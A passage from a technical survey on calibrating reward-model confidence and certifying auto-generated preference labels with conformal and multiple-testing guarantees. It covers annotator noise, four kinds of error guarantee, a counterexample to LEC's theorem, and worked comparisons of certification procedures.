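A simplified case shows why. Suppose the cube stops at position 1 half the time and at position 3 half the time, but never at position 2. The judge prefers whichever position is closer to where the cube stopped, so position 2 beats position 1 when the cube stops at 3, and beats position 3 when it stops at 1. Each position therefore wins half its comparisons against each of the others. Bradley-Terry training gives all three equal strength, which puts one third of the probability on position 2, where the cube never stops. More comparisons don't help, because equal strengths are the correct solution to the training problem. The distortion did not appear when Shi and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with a loss that took the judge's rule into account.

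This is less alarming for reward models than the title suggests, because a reward model's probability is meant to be the chance of winning a comparison, which is what the comparisons measure. It is a mistake to read a single response's score as the chance that the response is correct or safe, because preference labels alone don't provide that probability.

### Recalibration

If a reward model's probabilities are miscalibrated, a developer can adjust them using held-out human labels. Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one number, T, chosen to give the lowest loss on those labels. With T = 2, a difference of 3 becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. A T below 1 raises confidence instead, but the preferred response stays the same for any positive T.

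Isotonic regression, which PerSPL applies to scores, is more flexible. Suppose a developer sorts the held-out pairs by confidence into five equal groups and finds accuracies of 55%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them at 67.5%, and each group's accuracy becomes its new confidence. This can fix a model that is overconfident in the middle of the range and underconfident at the top, which a single T cannot do. But it needs more labels and can be wrong at the extremes of the confidence range. If the ten most confident pairs are all right, their new confidence is 100%, but this would happen about 35% of the time even with a true accuracy of 90%.

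Both methods use only the confidence, so they adjust code and poetry in the same way if the model gave them equal confidence. Park and colleagues tested both on process reward models, along with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. All three worked best where the model overestimated nearly everything, and they typically failed on the AIME problems. Park and colleagues got better results by retraining the model's output layer to predict success from the question and the steps so far, using 500 questions for calibration. The ECE on AIME fell below 10% for all six language models. The lowest figure, 0.4%, was for a model that solves fewer than 1% of the problems, where predicting failure every time would do almost as well.

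After recalibration, labels that pass a hand-set cut-off of 0.8 should be correct at least about 80% of the time on data like the held-out labels. This is an estimate with no proven bound, and it can fail when the data change.

### Whose label counts as correct

All these measurements need a correct answer for comparison, which for preferences is usually a human annotation. Annotators make mistakes and also disagree for good reasons. Shen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement was 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

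Start with random mistakes. Suppose an annotator marks the wrong response with probability ρ, regardless of the pair or the model's answer, and let e be the model's true error rate. The annotator's label will differ from the model's when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured error = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e).

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random (ρ = 10%), a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 14%. Random flips raise the measured error above the true error whenever the model is right more than half the time.

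A conformal guarantee calibrated on noisy labels is too cautious. It limits how often the model disagrees with those labels, but the model's true error rate is lower than its disagreement rate when most of its labels are right. The developer therefore rejects more pairs than necessary. If 10% of the annotations are wrong (ρ = 10%), even a perfect model disagrees with 10% of them, so no threshold can bring measured error down to 5%. If the developer asks for 95% coverage instead, at least half the prediction sets must contain both labels.

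The noise can be substantial. If two annotators err independently at the same rate ρ, they agree with probability 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ), so 73% agreement implies that ρ is about 16%. The 60% agreement on summaries in Banerjee and colleagues' small test would put ρ at about 28%. These averages probably overstate the noise on pairs that a good model is confident about, since those are more likely to have a clear winner.

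Someone who knew ρ could solve the equation for the true error, which is (measured error − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ), but the result is sensitive to ρ. In the example above, setting ρ to 12% instead of 10% would cut the estimated error from 5% to 2.6%. A limit that relies on this correction is no longer distribution-free, because it depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because the model can learn them. Suppose annotators tend to choose the longer answer even when it is worse, and the reward model has learned to do the same from their labels. Out of 100 accepted labels, the model might wrongly disagree with the annotators on 5 and share their mistake on another 10. If it is right on the rest, the measured error is 5% and the true error is 15%. A 5% guarantee would hold for agreement with these annotators but would not cover the shared mistakes. Labels from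 people without the bias might reveal the problem, but more labels from the same annotators would not.

Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B, a model that gives A a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated against a randomly chosen annotator, but badly under-confident against the majority vote of a large panel, which would almost always choose A. The developer has to decide whether the labels should match individual annotators or the majority before collecting the calibration set, and any guarantee applies only to that choice.

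The choice of reference label can change the results considerably. Suppose annotators independently err 20% of the time and the model errs 5% of the time. Measured against one annotator, the model's error is 23%. Measured against the majority of three annotators, which is wrong about 10% of the time, it is about 14%. Using the majority therefore allows a much stricter error target, but triples the labelling cost.

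A 2026 position paper by Ghafouri and colleagues raises the more basic doubt that annotations may not express real preferences. If an annotator has no settled view and picks a response only because the form requires it, there is no true label for the model to match. A guarantee would still limit disagreement with annotations collected in the same way, but it would be hard to say why this limit matters.

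### Validity without calibration

A threshold computed from human labels doesn't take the model's confidence at face value. The coverage proof for split conformal prediction uses only the rank of each score, so it holds whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80% accuracy or 55%. Temperature scaling preserves those ranks, so a conformal threshold computed after scaling gives every pair the same prediction set as one computed before. Scaling can rescue a hand-set cut-off of 0.8, but it makes no difference to a computed one. (Isotonic regression can make a small difference, because it creates ties.)

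Shi and colleagues' robot experiment illustrates the difference, although they did not use conformal prediction. Their system cancelled a push when the predicted probability of an accident exceeded 0.23, a threshold they had chosen for the original model. After the distorting training, the system wrongly cancelled about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before. Choosing a new threshold on held-out outcomes, between 0.42 and 0.46, removed the loss. The probabilities were still wrong, but they mostly still put the riskier pushes above the safer ones. (The order was not perfect, since the system remained somewhat worse at choosing between different pushes.)

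A computed threshold can accept many labels only if the reward model is more confident when it is right. For example, suppose three reward models each agree with annotators on 80% of 10,000 pairs, and a developer will tolerate 5% errors among the accepted labels. The first model's 4,000 most confident labels contain 200 errors, so a valid procedure can accept roughly 4,000 labels. The second model's errors are spread more evenly across confidence levels, and only its 300 most confident labels meet the target. The third model is no more accurate when it is confident than when it isn't, so the procedure should accept almost nothing. Less informative confidence scores leave the developer with fewer usable labels, but the 5% limit still holds.

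## Choosing which error rate to guarantee

The threshold for accepting labels depends on which human labels are sampled for calibration, so the error rate among the accepted labels does too. A guarantee can limit the average error rate over all such samples, or limit the error rate for nearly all of them. Errors can be measured as a share of the accepted labels or of the whole dataset. No method can guarantee that each accepted label has at most a 10% chance of being wrong without assumptions about the model and the data, though this is the most natural reading of "at most 10% of the accepted labels are wrong".

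### Four guarantees

Suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled pairs and will tolerate 10% errors. In each run, the developer draws a calibration set, computes a threshold θ and applies it to the batch. R labels pass, and V of them are wrong. Let e(θ) be the selective error rate of that threshold, and let W be the number of wrong labels in a finished dataset of N pairs, some labelled by annotators and the rest by the model.

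| Guarantee | Formula | What it permits on a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| FLR limit | E[V / max(R, 1)] ≤ α | Any share of the batch can be wrong if other runs make up for it |
| High-probability limit | P(e(θ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | No limit at all, but such runs have a probability of at most δ |
| Pooled limit | E[V] / E[R] ≤ α | Any share can be wrong, but large batches weigh more in the average |
| Total-error limit | P(W / N ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ | No limit, with probability at most δ; even on a good run, the model's own labels can be far worse than ε |

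*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proves the FLR limit for a method called Conformal Labeling, assuming independent draws from one distribution. The limit applies to the average error rate across runs, where each run counts equally however many labels it accepts. Suppose half of all runs accept 1,000 labels with 2% wrong, and the other half accept 9,000 with 18% wrong. The FLR is 10%, but pooling the labels from many runs would give 1,640 errors in every 10,000, or 16.4%, so the pooled limit fails. The high-probability limit also fails for any δ below one half, because half the runs have an error rate above 10%.

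The pooled limit formalizes the statement "an accepted label has at most a 10% chance of being wrong", where the chance is taken over both the calibration draw and the new pair. The difference between the FLR and the pooled rate matters when calibration labels are scarce. With large batches and large calibration sets, the threshold barely varies between runs and the two rates become nearly equal.

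*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) proves the total-error limit. In its method, annotators label every pair on which the model is too uncertain, and the limit covers the combined dataset. The method treats the pairs as fixed, so the only randomness is in which pairs the annotators check, and the guarantee needs no assumption about where the pairs came from. But the error rate among the model's labels can still be high. If the model labels 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs and ε is 5%, the limit allows up to 500 wrong labels in the dataset. If the annotators make no mistakes, all 500 could be the model's, which would be a quarter of its labels.

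### Why no rule can guarantee the pooled limit

Suppose a developer has 20 calibration pairs, sets α = 0.10, and uses a judge that is wrong 30% of the time. The judge gives every pair the same confidence, so any threshold accepts either the whole batch or nothing.

One published rule works as follows. For each calibration pair above the threshold, take 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and subtract α. Accept if the sum is at most −1. With k errors in 20 pairs the sum is k − 2, so the rule accepts everything when k is 0 or 1. The probability of that is

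0.7^20 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7^19 ≈ 0.0008 + 0.0068 = 0.0076, or about 0.8%.

In those rare runs the developer gets 10,000 labels, about 3,000 of them wrong. In all other runs the developer gets none. The pooled error rate is therefore

(0.0076 × 3,000) / (0.0076 × 10,000) = 30%.

The small probability cancels because the pooled rate includes only runs that accept something. More calibration pairs would make those runs rarer but leave the rate at 30%.

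Only a rule that never accepts a label satisfies the pooled limit for every distribution. Suppose a rule accepts at least occasionally for some model and some data. If we keep the same pairs and confidences but make each label wrong with probability 30%, independently of everything else, then every pattern of right and wrong calibration labels is possible. That includes the patterns that led the rule to accept, so it will still accept occasionally. The new label is wrong 30% of the time whether or not the rule accepts it, so 30% of accepted labels are wrong.

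Statisticians have known a version of this problem for decades. Gui and colleagues recount that Benjamini and Hochberg preferred the false discovery rate to its pooled version because no procedure can control the pooled rate when every discovery is false. The calibration set would reveal a judge that is always wrong, so the judge that is wrong 30% of the time is the more relevant example.

The FLR limit still holds in this example because an empty batch counts as zero, which makes the FLR 0.0076 × 30%, or 0.23%. The high-probability limit also holds, because the error rate exceeds 10% in only 0.76% of calibration draws, well below a δ of 5%.

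The rule still doesn't guarantee the high-probability limit. If the judge were wrong 11% of the time, the rule would accept everything in 34% of draws, and each of those draws would break the 10% limit. A rule that guarantees the limit at δ = 5% has to be stricter. A judge with a 10% error rate gets 20 pairs in a row right 12% of the time, so 20 correct labels aren't enough evidence. It takes 29 correct labels in a row, since 0.9^29 is 4.7%.

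The FLR limit also gives less protection than it seems to. Conformal Labeling breaks ties at random, so it can accept part of a batch even when every label has the same confidence. With this judge and 20 calibration pairs, it accepts at least one label in about 33% of runs, usually accepting only a few. On average, 30% of the labels accepted in those runs are wrong. The FLR is still just under 10%, but only because the other two thirds of runs accept nothing and count as zero error. A developer who relies on an FLR limit should also check that an empty batch is unlikely.

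### The error in LEC

The rule in the example comes from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. LEC stands for "linear expectation constraints". Their main theorem asserts the pooled limit for any exchangeable data, so the judge that is wrong 30% of the time is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. (*SCOPE*, a 2026 method for language-model judges, uses the same rule and the same step in its proof.)

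To see where the proof fails, give each pair a value D. It is 1 − α if the rule accepts the pair and the label is wrong, −α if the rule accepts it and the label is right, and 0 if the rule rejects it. The pooled limit holds exactly when the expected D of the new pair is at most zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Whenever the rule accepts anything, the D values of the n calibration pairs sum to at most −1, by construction.
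2. By exchangeability, the expected D of the new pair equals the expected average of all n + 1 values.
3. The new pair's D is at most 1, so the total of all n + 1 values is at most zero, and so is the average.

Step 2 is wrong because the rule computes the threshold from the n calibration pairs alone, and accepts because their errors happen to be few. In the example, the new pair's expected D is 0.0076 × (0.3 − 0.1), or +0.0015, while the expected average over all 21 pairs is −0.0003. Step 2 requires these two numbers to be equal. It would hold if the threshold depended on all n + 1 pairs in the same way. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) states that selected examples remain exchangeable if the selection rule has this symmetry.

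The problem would remain if the judge's confidences were all different but unrelated to its errors. The rule would then accept something in about 3% of draws, because it could also stop near the top of the ranking when the labels there happened to contain few errors. Still, 30% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

LEC works well in experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues calibrated on about 5,000 questions with a 5% target and measured an average error of 4.97% for one model over 500 random splits. On TriviaQA with the same target, LEC accepted 72% of another model's correct answers, compared with 62% for a rule based on exact binomial confidence bounds. Some of that difference arises because the binomial rule is designed to meet the high-probability limit, which is stricter. The reported error averages the share of wrong answers over splits,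 so it estimates the FLR rather than the pooled rate, though the two should be almost the same with thousands of calibration examples and informative confidences. The results support LEC as a practical rule, but they don't show that the theorem is correct, since it is supposed to hold for small calibration sets and bad judges too.

### Why conformal risk control needs a monotone loss

The LEC proof borrows its flawed step from conformal risk control, where the same kind of argument is valid. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from coverage to other losses. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold θ rises. The method picks the smallest θ for which

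(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Angelopoulos separates the proof into parts that make the role of monotonicity clear:

1. Imagine an observer who can also see the new pair's loss, and who picks the smallest threshold θ* at which the average loss over all n + 1 pairs is at most α. This choice treats every pair alike, so the new pair's expected loss at θ* is at most α.
2. The developer can't see the new loss and adds 1, the largest possible value. The developer's threshold therefore also meets the observer's condition, so it is at least θ*.
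3. The loss never increases with the threshold, so the new pair's loss at the developer's threshold is no higher than at θ*.

To express selective error as an expected loss, Angelopoulos assigns a loss of 1 to an accepted wrong label, 0 to an accepted right one and α to a rejected pair. The expected loss is at most α exactly when the pooled limit holds. However, this loss isn't monotone in the threshold. With α = 0.1, raising the threshold enough to reject a wrong label lowers that pair's loss from 1 to 0.1, but rejecting a right one raises its loss from 0 to 0.1. Step 3 requires monotonicity, so it fails for this loss.

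A developer can restore monotonicity by assigning a loss of 1 to an accepted wrong label and 0 to everything else. Conformal risk control then limits the probability that a label is both accepted *and* wrong. With α = 0.10, the developer should expect at most 1,000 wrong labels from the 10,000 pairs, but the limit is the same whether the model labels 9,000 of them or 1,000. LEC has this weaker guarantee because its condition is always at least as strict as conformal risk control's. Total error is also monotone, because accepting more model labels can only add errors to the finished dataset. Candès and colleagues can therefore compare every possible threshold without correcting for the number they try.

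*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a counterexample that shows how large the expected loss can get when the loss is not monotone. Many settings are equally bad, one is safe, and the losses at different settings are independent. The method searches in order and stops at the first setting that looks acceptable. With the numbers used above (a 30% loss, 20 calibration pairs and α = 0.10), each bad setting has a 0.76% chance of looking acceptable. The expected loss is about 2% with 10 bad settings, but it rises to 16% with 100, because at least one of them looks acceptable 54% of the time.

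For m candidate settings and n independently drawn calibration examples, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most roughly √(log(2m) / 2n), provided the last setting has an expected loss of at most α. For 100 settings, the full bound on the excess is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration examples and 0.018 with 10,000. They also show that some distributions produce an excess about this large, so a better proof for the same rule would not remove it. The excess is usually much smaller for confidence thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same pairs and their losses are far from independent.

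### How large the gap is in practice

Angelopoulos's stability bound takes advantage of this. His rule is LEC's without the safety margin: it picks the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate among accepted pairs is at most α. He asks how far that threshold moves when one pair drops out of the data. Rank all n + 1 pairs by confidence, and let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves when any single pair is removed. If all the confidences are distinct, the expected loss is at most α + β, where

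β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

This β limits the excess errors per pair in the *batch*, including the rejected pairs. Written out, the bound is

P(wrong and accepted) ≤ α × P(accepted) + β,

and dividing by the acceptance probability gives

pooled error rate ≤ α + β / P(accepted).

The corollary in Angelopoulos's paper, as printed, omits this division by the acceptance probability, which matters when acceptance is rare. Suppose n is 1,000, α is 0.10 and the threshold moves by five places on average, so β is about 0.009. The limit is 11.8% if the rule accepts half the pairs, but 55% if it accepts 2% of them. The judge that is wrong 30% of the time is an extreme case. Under LEC's rule it produces only 0.0015 excess errors per pair, but the acceptance probability is 0.0076, so the excess error rate among accepted pairs is 20 percentage points.

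The gap is small when confidence ranks errors well. Angelopoulos shows that E[K] is at most the expected number of places in the ranking where the number of errors so far exceeds α times the number of pairs so far by roughly one or two. With a good ranking, the error rate among accepted pairs rises past 10% quickly and only once, so there are few such places and removing one pair moves the threshold only slightly. If the error rate stays close to 10% over hundreds of pairs, removing one pair can change whether the rule accepts all the others.

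Angelopoulos calibrated a classifier on 1,000 examples from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and estimated β at 0.006. Without correction, the accuracy of the accepted labels was just under the 90% target. Even if the classifier had labelled only half the images, that β would have added only 1.2 percentage points to the error limit. However, he estimated β by resampling the calibration data and left proving that such estimates are reliable to future work, so subtracting the estimate from α is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee the pooled limit.

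### Two alternatives with valid proofs

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) avoids the pooled limit, which it describes as difficult to control in finite samples without a model of the data. It uses e-values, non-negative numbers that measure evidence. Let L be 1 if the new label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The method computes a number E for the new pair such that the expected value of L × E is at most 1, and accepts the label if E is at least 1/α. If an accepted label is wrong, L × E is at least 1/α, which happens with probability at most α. For a batch, the method passes the e-values to a multiple-testing procedure to obtain the FLR limit.

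Their construction also fixes the step that fails in LEC. The threshold in each e-value depends on the new pair as well as the calibration pairs. Since the new pair's loss is unknown, the method takes the smallest e-value over all possible values of that loss. The proof needs only exchangeability, a bounded loss, and a model and confidence score trained without the calibration data or the batch. It also covers losses between 0 and 1, so a developer could give a mistake on a close pair a smaller loss than one on a clear pair.

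Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, prove the high-probability limit and add a minimum acceptance rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, their procedure either reports that no candidate threshold qualifies or returns one with a selective error rate of at most α and an acceptance rate above the chosen minimum. It computes confidence bounds for all candidates at once, so the guarantee holds even though selective error can rise or fall as the threshold changes.

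Yu and Liu make stronger assumptions than Bai and Jin. Their method needs independent draws from one distribution, and the developer must fix the model, the candidate thresholds and the targets before looking at the certification data. It also needs at least 32 × log(32m/δ) / π certification examples, where m is the number of candidate thresholds and π the acceptance floor. For 20 candidates, δ = 5% and a floor of 20%, that is about 1,500 labelled pairs. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that any threshold will pass. If half the pairs were above a threshold and 5% of those were wrong, certifying a 10% limit would take roughly 2,300 pairs under their formula. Yu and Liu found that a simpler bound did better on one of their three datasets, so a developer with few labels should probably try other methods first.

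### Which guarantee suits training data

A developer usually trains on one large batch, chosen with one calibration set. The high-probability limit fits this case best because it applies to the specific threshold the developer uses. It limits the underlying error rate, and in a large batch the actual share of wrong labels will be close to that rate. If 4,000 accepted labels each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the actual share will nearly always be between 8.5% and 11.5%.

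The FLR limit guarantees much less about a single batch. With an FLR of 10%, the chance that at least half the batch is wrong could still be as high as 20%. The limit better suits a developer who labels many batches, each with its own calibration set, because good and bad batches average out. A fixed threshold that meets the high-probability limit also keeps the FLR below α + δ, because runs with an error rate above α have a probability of at most δ and can't be more than 100% wrong. A developer who wants both guarantees could set α and δ to 5% each and get an FLR of at most 10%.

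The total-error limit is useful if annotators will label every pair the model rejects. Banerjee and colleagues estimated $1.30 per label, so labeling 8,000 rejected pairs would cost about $10,400. A self-training loop normally discards those pairs instead, so all the new data carries the model's labels. The only limit on the error rate of those labels is then the one implied by ε and the number of pairs accepted.

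## Certifying one batch of labels

Three published procedures set the threshold for a single batch with a proven limit on error. The first computes an upper confidence bound on the selective error rate and guarantees the high-probability limit. Conformal Labeling guarantees the FLR limit. Probably approximately correct (PAC) labeling mixes the model's labels with human ones and guarantees the total-error limit. With a 10% target on the same invented batch of 10,000 response pairs, the first procedure keeps about 3,500 of the model's labels, of which roughly 6% are wrong; Conformal Labeling keeps about 6,000, of which roughly 10% are wrong; and PAC labeling keeps about 6,150, of which roughly 12% are wrong.

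### The example batch

A developer has 11,000 unlabelled pairs, draws 1,000 at random and pays annotators to label them. These 1,000 are the calibration set, and the other 10,000 are the batch. The reward model disagrees with the annotators on 200 of the 1,000, so accepting all of the model's labels would make about 20% of them wrong. The table shows how the errors add up as the threshold falls. For simplicity, we assume that the batch has the same share of pairs above each threshold as the calibration set.

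| Confidence threshold | Calibration pairs accepted | Wrong | Observed error | 95% upper bound | Batch labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 2,000 |
| 0.90 | 350 | 21 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 3,500 |
| 0.85 | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 10.3% | 5,000 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 58 | 9.7% | 11.9% | 6,000 |
| 0.75 | 680 | 80 | 11.8% | 14.0% | 6,800 |
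| 0.70 | 750 | 105 | 14.0% | 16.3% | 7,500 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 22.2% | 10,000 |

### An upper confidence bound at each threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use this procedure to decide when to trust a language model's judgement of a preference pair. It works the same way for a reward model:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, choose the target α, the failure probability δ and a list of thresholds from strict to loose. Here α is 10% and δ is 5%.
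2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted calibration pairs and the wrong labels among them.
3. Compute a 95% upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is at most α, go to the next threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, accept nothing.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is calculated from the binomial distribution. At a threshold of 0.95, the model got 8 of 200 accepted pairs wrong, an observed error of 4%. If the true error rate were 7.1%, a sample of 200 would contain 8 or fewer errors 5% of the time, and less often at any higher rate, so the upper bound is 7.1%. The calculation is exact for independent draws and requires no assumption about the model.

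In the example, the first three thresholds pass. The fourth, 0.85, has an observed error of 8%, but its upper bound is 10.3%, so the procedure stops there. The developer uses 0.90 and accepts 3,500 labels.

The procedure tests several thresholds without adjusting for their number. This may seem suspicious, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and more tests normally raise the chance of at least one mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates give that chance as 1 − (1 − δ)^N for N independent tests, which is 64% for 20 tests at δ = 5%.

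Stopping at the first failure removes the problem. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea, called fixed-sequence testing, from multiple testing to the calibration of prediction models. Every threshold before the first one whose true error rate is above 10% is safe. The procedure can therefore end on an unsafe threshold only if it passes that first unsafe one, which happens with probability at most 5%. Later unsafe thresholds add no risk, because the procedure reaches them only after wrongly passing the first. The argument doesn't need the error rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises, so it applies to selective error.

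The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound would need 99.75% confidence. The bound at 0.90 would then rise from 8.5% to about 10.5% and fail, which would leave the developer with 2,000 labels instead of 3,500.

(The proof printed in *Trust or Escalate* leaves out the fixed-sequence argument. It shows that the bound is valid for one fixed threshold and then applies it to the chosen threshold, which depends on the data. The theorem holds once the argument above fills the gap, at least for a list of thresholds fixed in advance.)

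The order of the thresholds must not depend on the calibration labels. Any order that meets this condition is valid, but a bad one wastes data. Jung and colleagues suggest starting from a very strict value such as 0.999, but few calibration pairs may have a confidence that high. If only 10 do, the upper bound is 26% even when all 10 are right, and the procedure stops before accepting anything. Defining the thresholds by rank within the unlabelled batch (the most confident 10%, then 15%, and so on) uses no labels and ensures that the first test has enough pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ split between them.

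The gap between the observed error and the bound shrinks as the calibration set grows. If the error at 0.85 stayed at 8%, about 640 accepted calibration pairs would bring the bound below 10%. That would take around 1,300 calibration pairs in total. The extra 300 calibration labels would cost about $390 at Banerjee and colleagues' price and add 1,500 labels to the accepted batch, which looks worthwhile.

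### Conformal Labeling

Conformal Labeling (Huang et al., 2025, revised 2026) tests the hypothesis that a label is wrong and accepts the label if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. The evidence comes from the calibration pairs that the model got wrong. If few of those had a confidence as high as the new label's, the new label is probably right.

1. Collect the n₀ calibration pairs that the model got wrong. Here n is 1,000 and n₀ is 200.
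2. For each label in the batch, count the wrong calibration pairs with higher confidence. Call this W.
3. Compute the label's p-value, (W + U) / (n₀ + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Sort the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest.
5. Find the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most α × (j / m) × (n + 1) / (n₀ + 1), and accept the j labels with the smallest p-values.

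A batch label with a confidence of 0.95 ranks below 8 wrong calibration pairs, so its p-value is between 8/201 and 9/201, or about 0.04. If the label were wrong, a p-value this small would occur about 4% of the time.

Steps 4 and 5 are the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard way to limit the false discovery rate, with one added factor. In the example, that factor is 1,001/201, or 4.98. At j = 6,000, the first 6,000 labels have at most 58 wrong calibration pairs above them, so their p-values are at most 59/201 = 0.294. This is below the limit of 0.1 × 0.6 × 4.98 = 0.299, so they pass. At j = 6,800, the p-value is about 0.40, which exceeds the limit of 0.34. The method accepts about 6,000 labels.

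Without the factor, it would accept only about 1,000 labels. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the error below α times the share of hypotheses that are true, which here is the 20% of labels that are wrong. A developer who asked for 10% would get 2% and lose most of the usable labels. The factor corrects for this by estimating the share of wrong labels from the calibration set.

Multiplying both sides of the condition in step 5 by n₀ + 1 shows what the method does in practice:

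W + U ≤ α × (n + 1) × (j / m).

The right-hand side is α times the number of calibration pairs one would expect above the threshold. So the method loosens the threshold until the observed error is about 10%, with almost no safety margin, which is why it accepts so many more labels than the upper confidence bound does.

### The FLR theorem

Let π₀ be the probability that the model's label is wrong. If the calibration pairs and the batch are independent draws from one distribution, Huang and colleagues prove that

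FLR ≤ α × [1 − (1 − π₀)^(n + 1)] ≤ α.

Their proof has three parts:

- Fix n₀ and the number of wrong labels in the batch, m₀. The wrong pairs in both sets come from the same distribution, so a wrong batch label is equally likely to hold any rank among them. Its p-value is therefore uniform between 0 and 1.
- The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be high or low together. Earlier work shows that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates this kind of dependence. At level q, it keeps the expected share of wrong labels at or below q × m₀/m, and here q is α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1).
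- Average over n₀ and m₀. The mean of m₀/m is π₀, and the mean of (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) is [1 − (1 − π₀)^(n + 1)] / π₀. The π₀ cancels, which leaves the bound.

In the example, the developer draws the calibration set from a fixed pool. Huang and colleagues describe such draws as independent, but they aren't quite, because no pair can appear twice. The average in the last part is still at most 1 for draws without replacement, so the limit holds.

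### Conformal selection and Conformal Alignment

The idea is older than Conformal Labeling. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, combined conformal p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select items whose unknown outcome is likely to exceed a chosen value. One use is screening a library of molecules for those that bind strongly to a target. Gui and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2024 as Conformal Alignment. They split the human-checked examples in two, trained a small predictor of output quality on one part, and used the other to calculate p-values.

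Huang and colleagues present their correction factor as an advance on these methods, which use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure without one. The difference is smaller than it sounds. Conformal Alignment defines the p-value as (1 + W) / (n + 1), dividing by the size of the whole calibration set instead of the number of wrong pairs in it. The acceptance condition is then

1 + W ≤ α × (n + 1) × (j / m),

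which is Conformal Labeling's condition with U replaced by 1. Given the same confidence scores, the two methods accept almost the same labels. Conformal Alignment's theorem also needs only exchangeability. What Conformal Labeling adds is mainly convenience: it uses the model's own confidence, so no labels go into training a separate predictor.

That predictor can be worth training when the model's own confidence is poor. Gui and colleagues tried accepting an answer whenever the language model gave it a probability of at least 1 − α of being right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this exceeded the target error rate and found fewer of the correct answers than Conformal Alignment did. Conformal Alignment's predictor was a logistic regression on features such as the agreement between 20 sampled answers, and a few hundred checked examples were enough to train and calibrate it.

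### Measured results

Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling on images, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, with 1,000 random splits of each dataset. None of the tasks involved preference pairs. The average error never exceeded the target and was usually just under it.

One of the paper's two prominent comparisons uses MATH-L5, a set of 721 hard mathematics problems, with answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and a target error of 5%. Conformal Labeling had an error of 4.72%, against 11.32% for SGR, a 2017 method that bounds the error at many thresholds and corrects for the number of thresholds. But SGR accepted only 1.16% of the answers, about five problems per split, so a single wrong answer could change its error rate a lot. In the experiment's other eight combinations of model and dataset, SGR's error was 2.17% or less. The more useful finding is that Conformal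 Labeling accepted 51% of the answers on MATH-L5 while staying under the target.

The second comparison is about power, the share of correct labels that a method accepts. On MATH-500, another mathematics set, Conformal Labeling accepted 95.27% of the correct answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 at a 5% target. The best alternative accepted 43.08%. It used the same p-values but estimated the share of wrong labels from the batch instead of the calibration set. This was an easy case because the model was wrong only 5.2% of the time, so accepting everything would nearly have met the target. Where the model made more errors, the gap was often smaller. With Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, power was 88% against 81% at a 10% target.

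The quality of the confidence score mattered more than the choice of procedure in some tests. On ImageNet with a 5% target, power was 64% when the score was the classifier's highest class probability and 12% when it was the energy score, although both scores met the target. On MATH-L5 with a 2.5% target, replacing a score based on token probabilities with the level of agreement among several sampled answers raised power from 27% to 95% for one model. Part of this gain came from better labels, since the majority answer was also more accurate than a single answer. Reward models that write out a verdict, such as GRAM-R² and ConsistRM, already sample several verdicts per pair and could use the agreement among them as the confidence score.

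Huang and colleagues also tried a simple search that loosens the threshold until the calibration error first exceeds the target. On MATH-L5 with the DeepSeek model, it found 9% of the correct answers, compared with 51% for Conformal Labeling. A few confident mistakes near the top of the ranking probably stop the search early. Step 5 can get past them because it looks for the *largest* j that passes, even if smaller values fail. Fixed-sequence testing has the same weakness as the simple search.

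### The error in a single run

The FLR limit applies to the average over many runs, but the developer has only one. With Qwen3-32B on MMLU and a 10% target, the share of wrong labels exceeded 10% in 48% of runs when the calibration set had 1,000 questions. The excess was small, with the share below 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With only 10 calibration questions, nine runs out of ten had a share below 21.4%.

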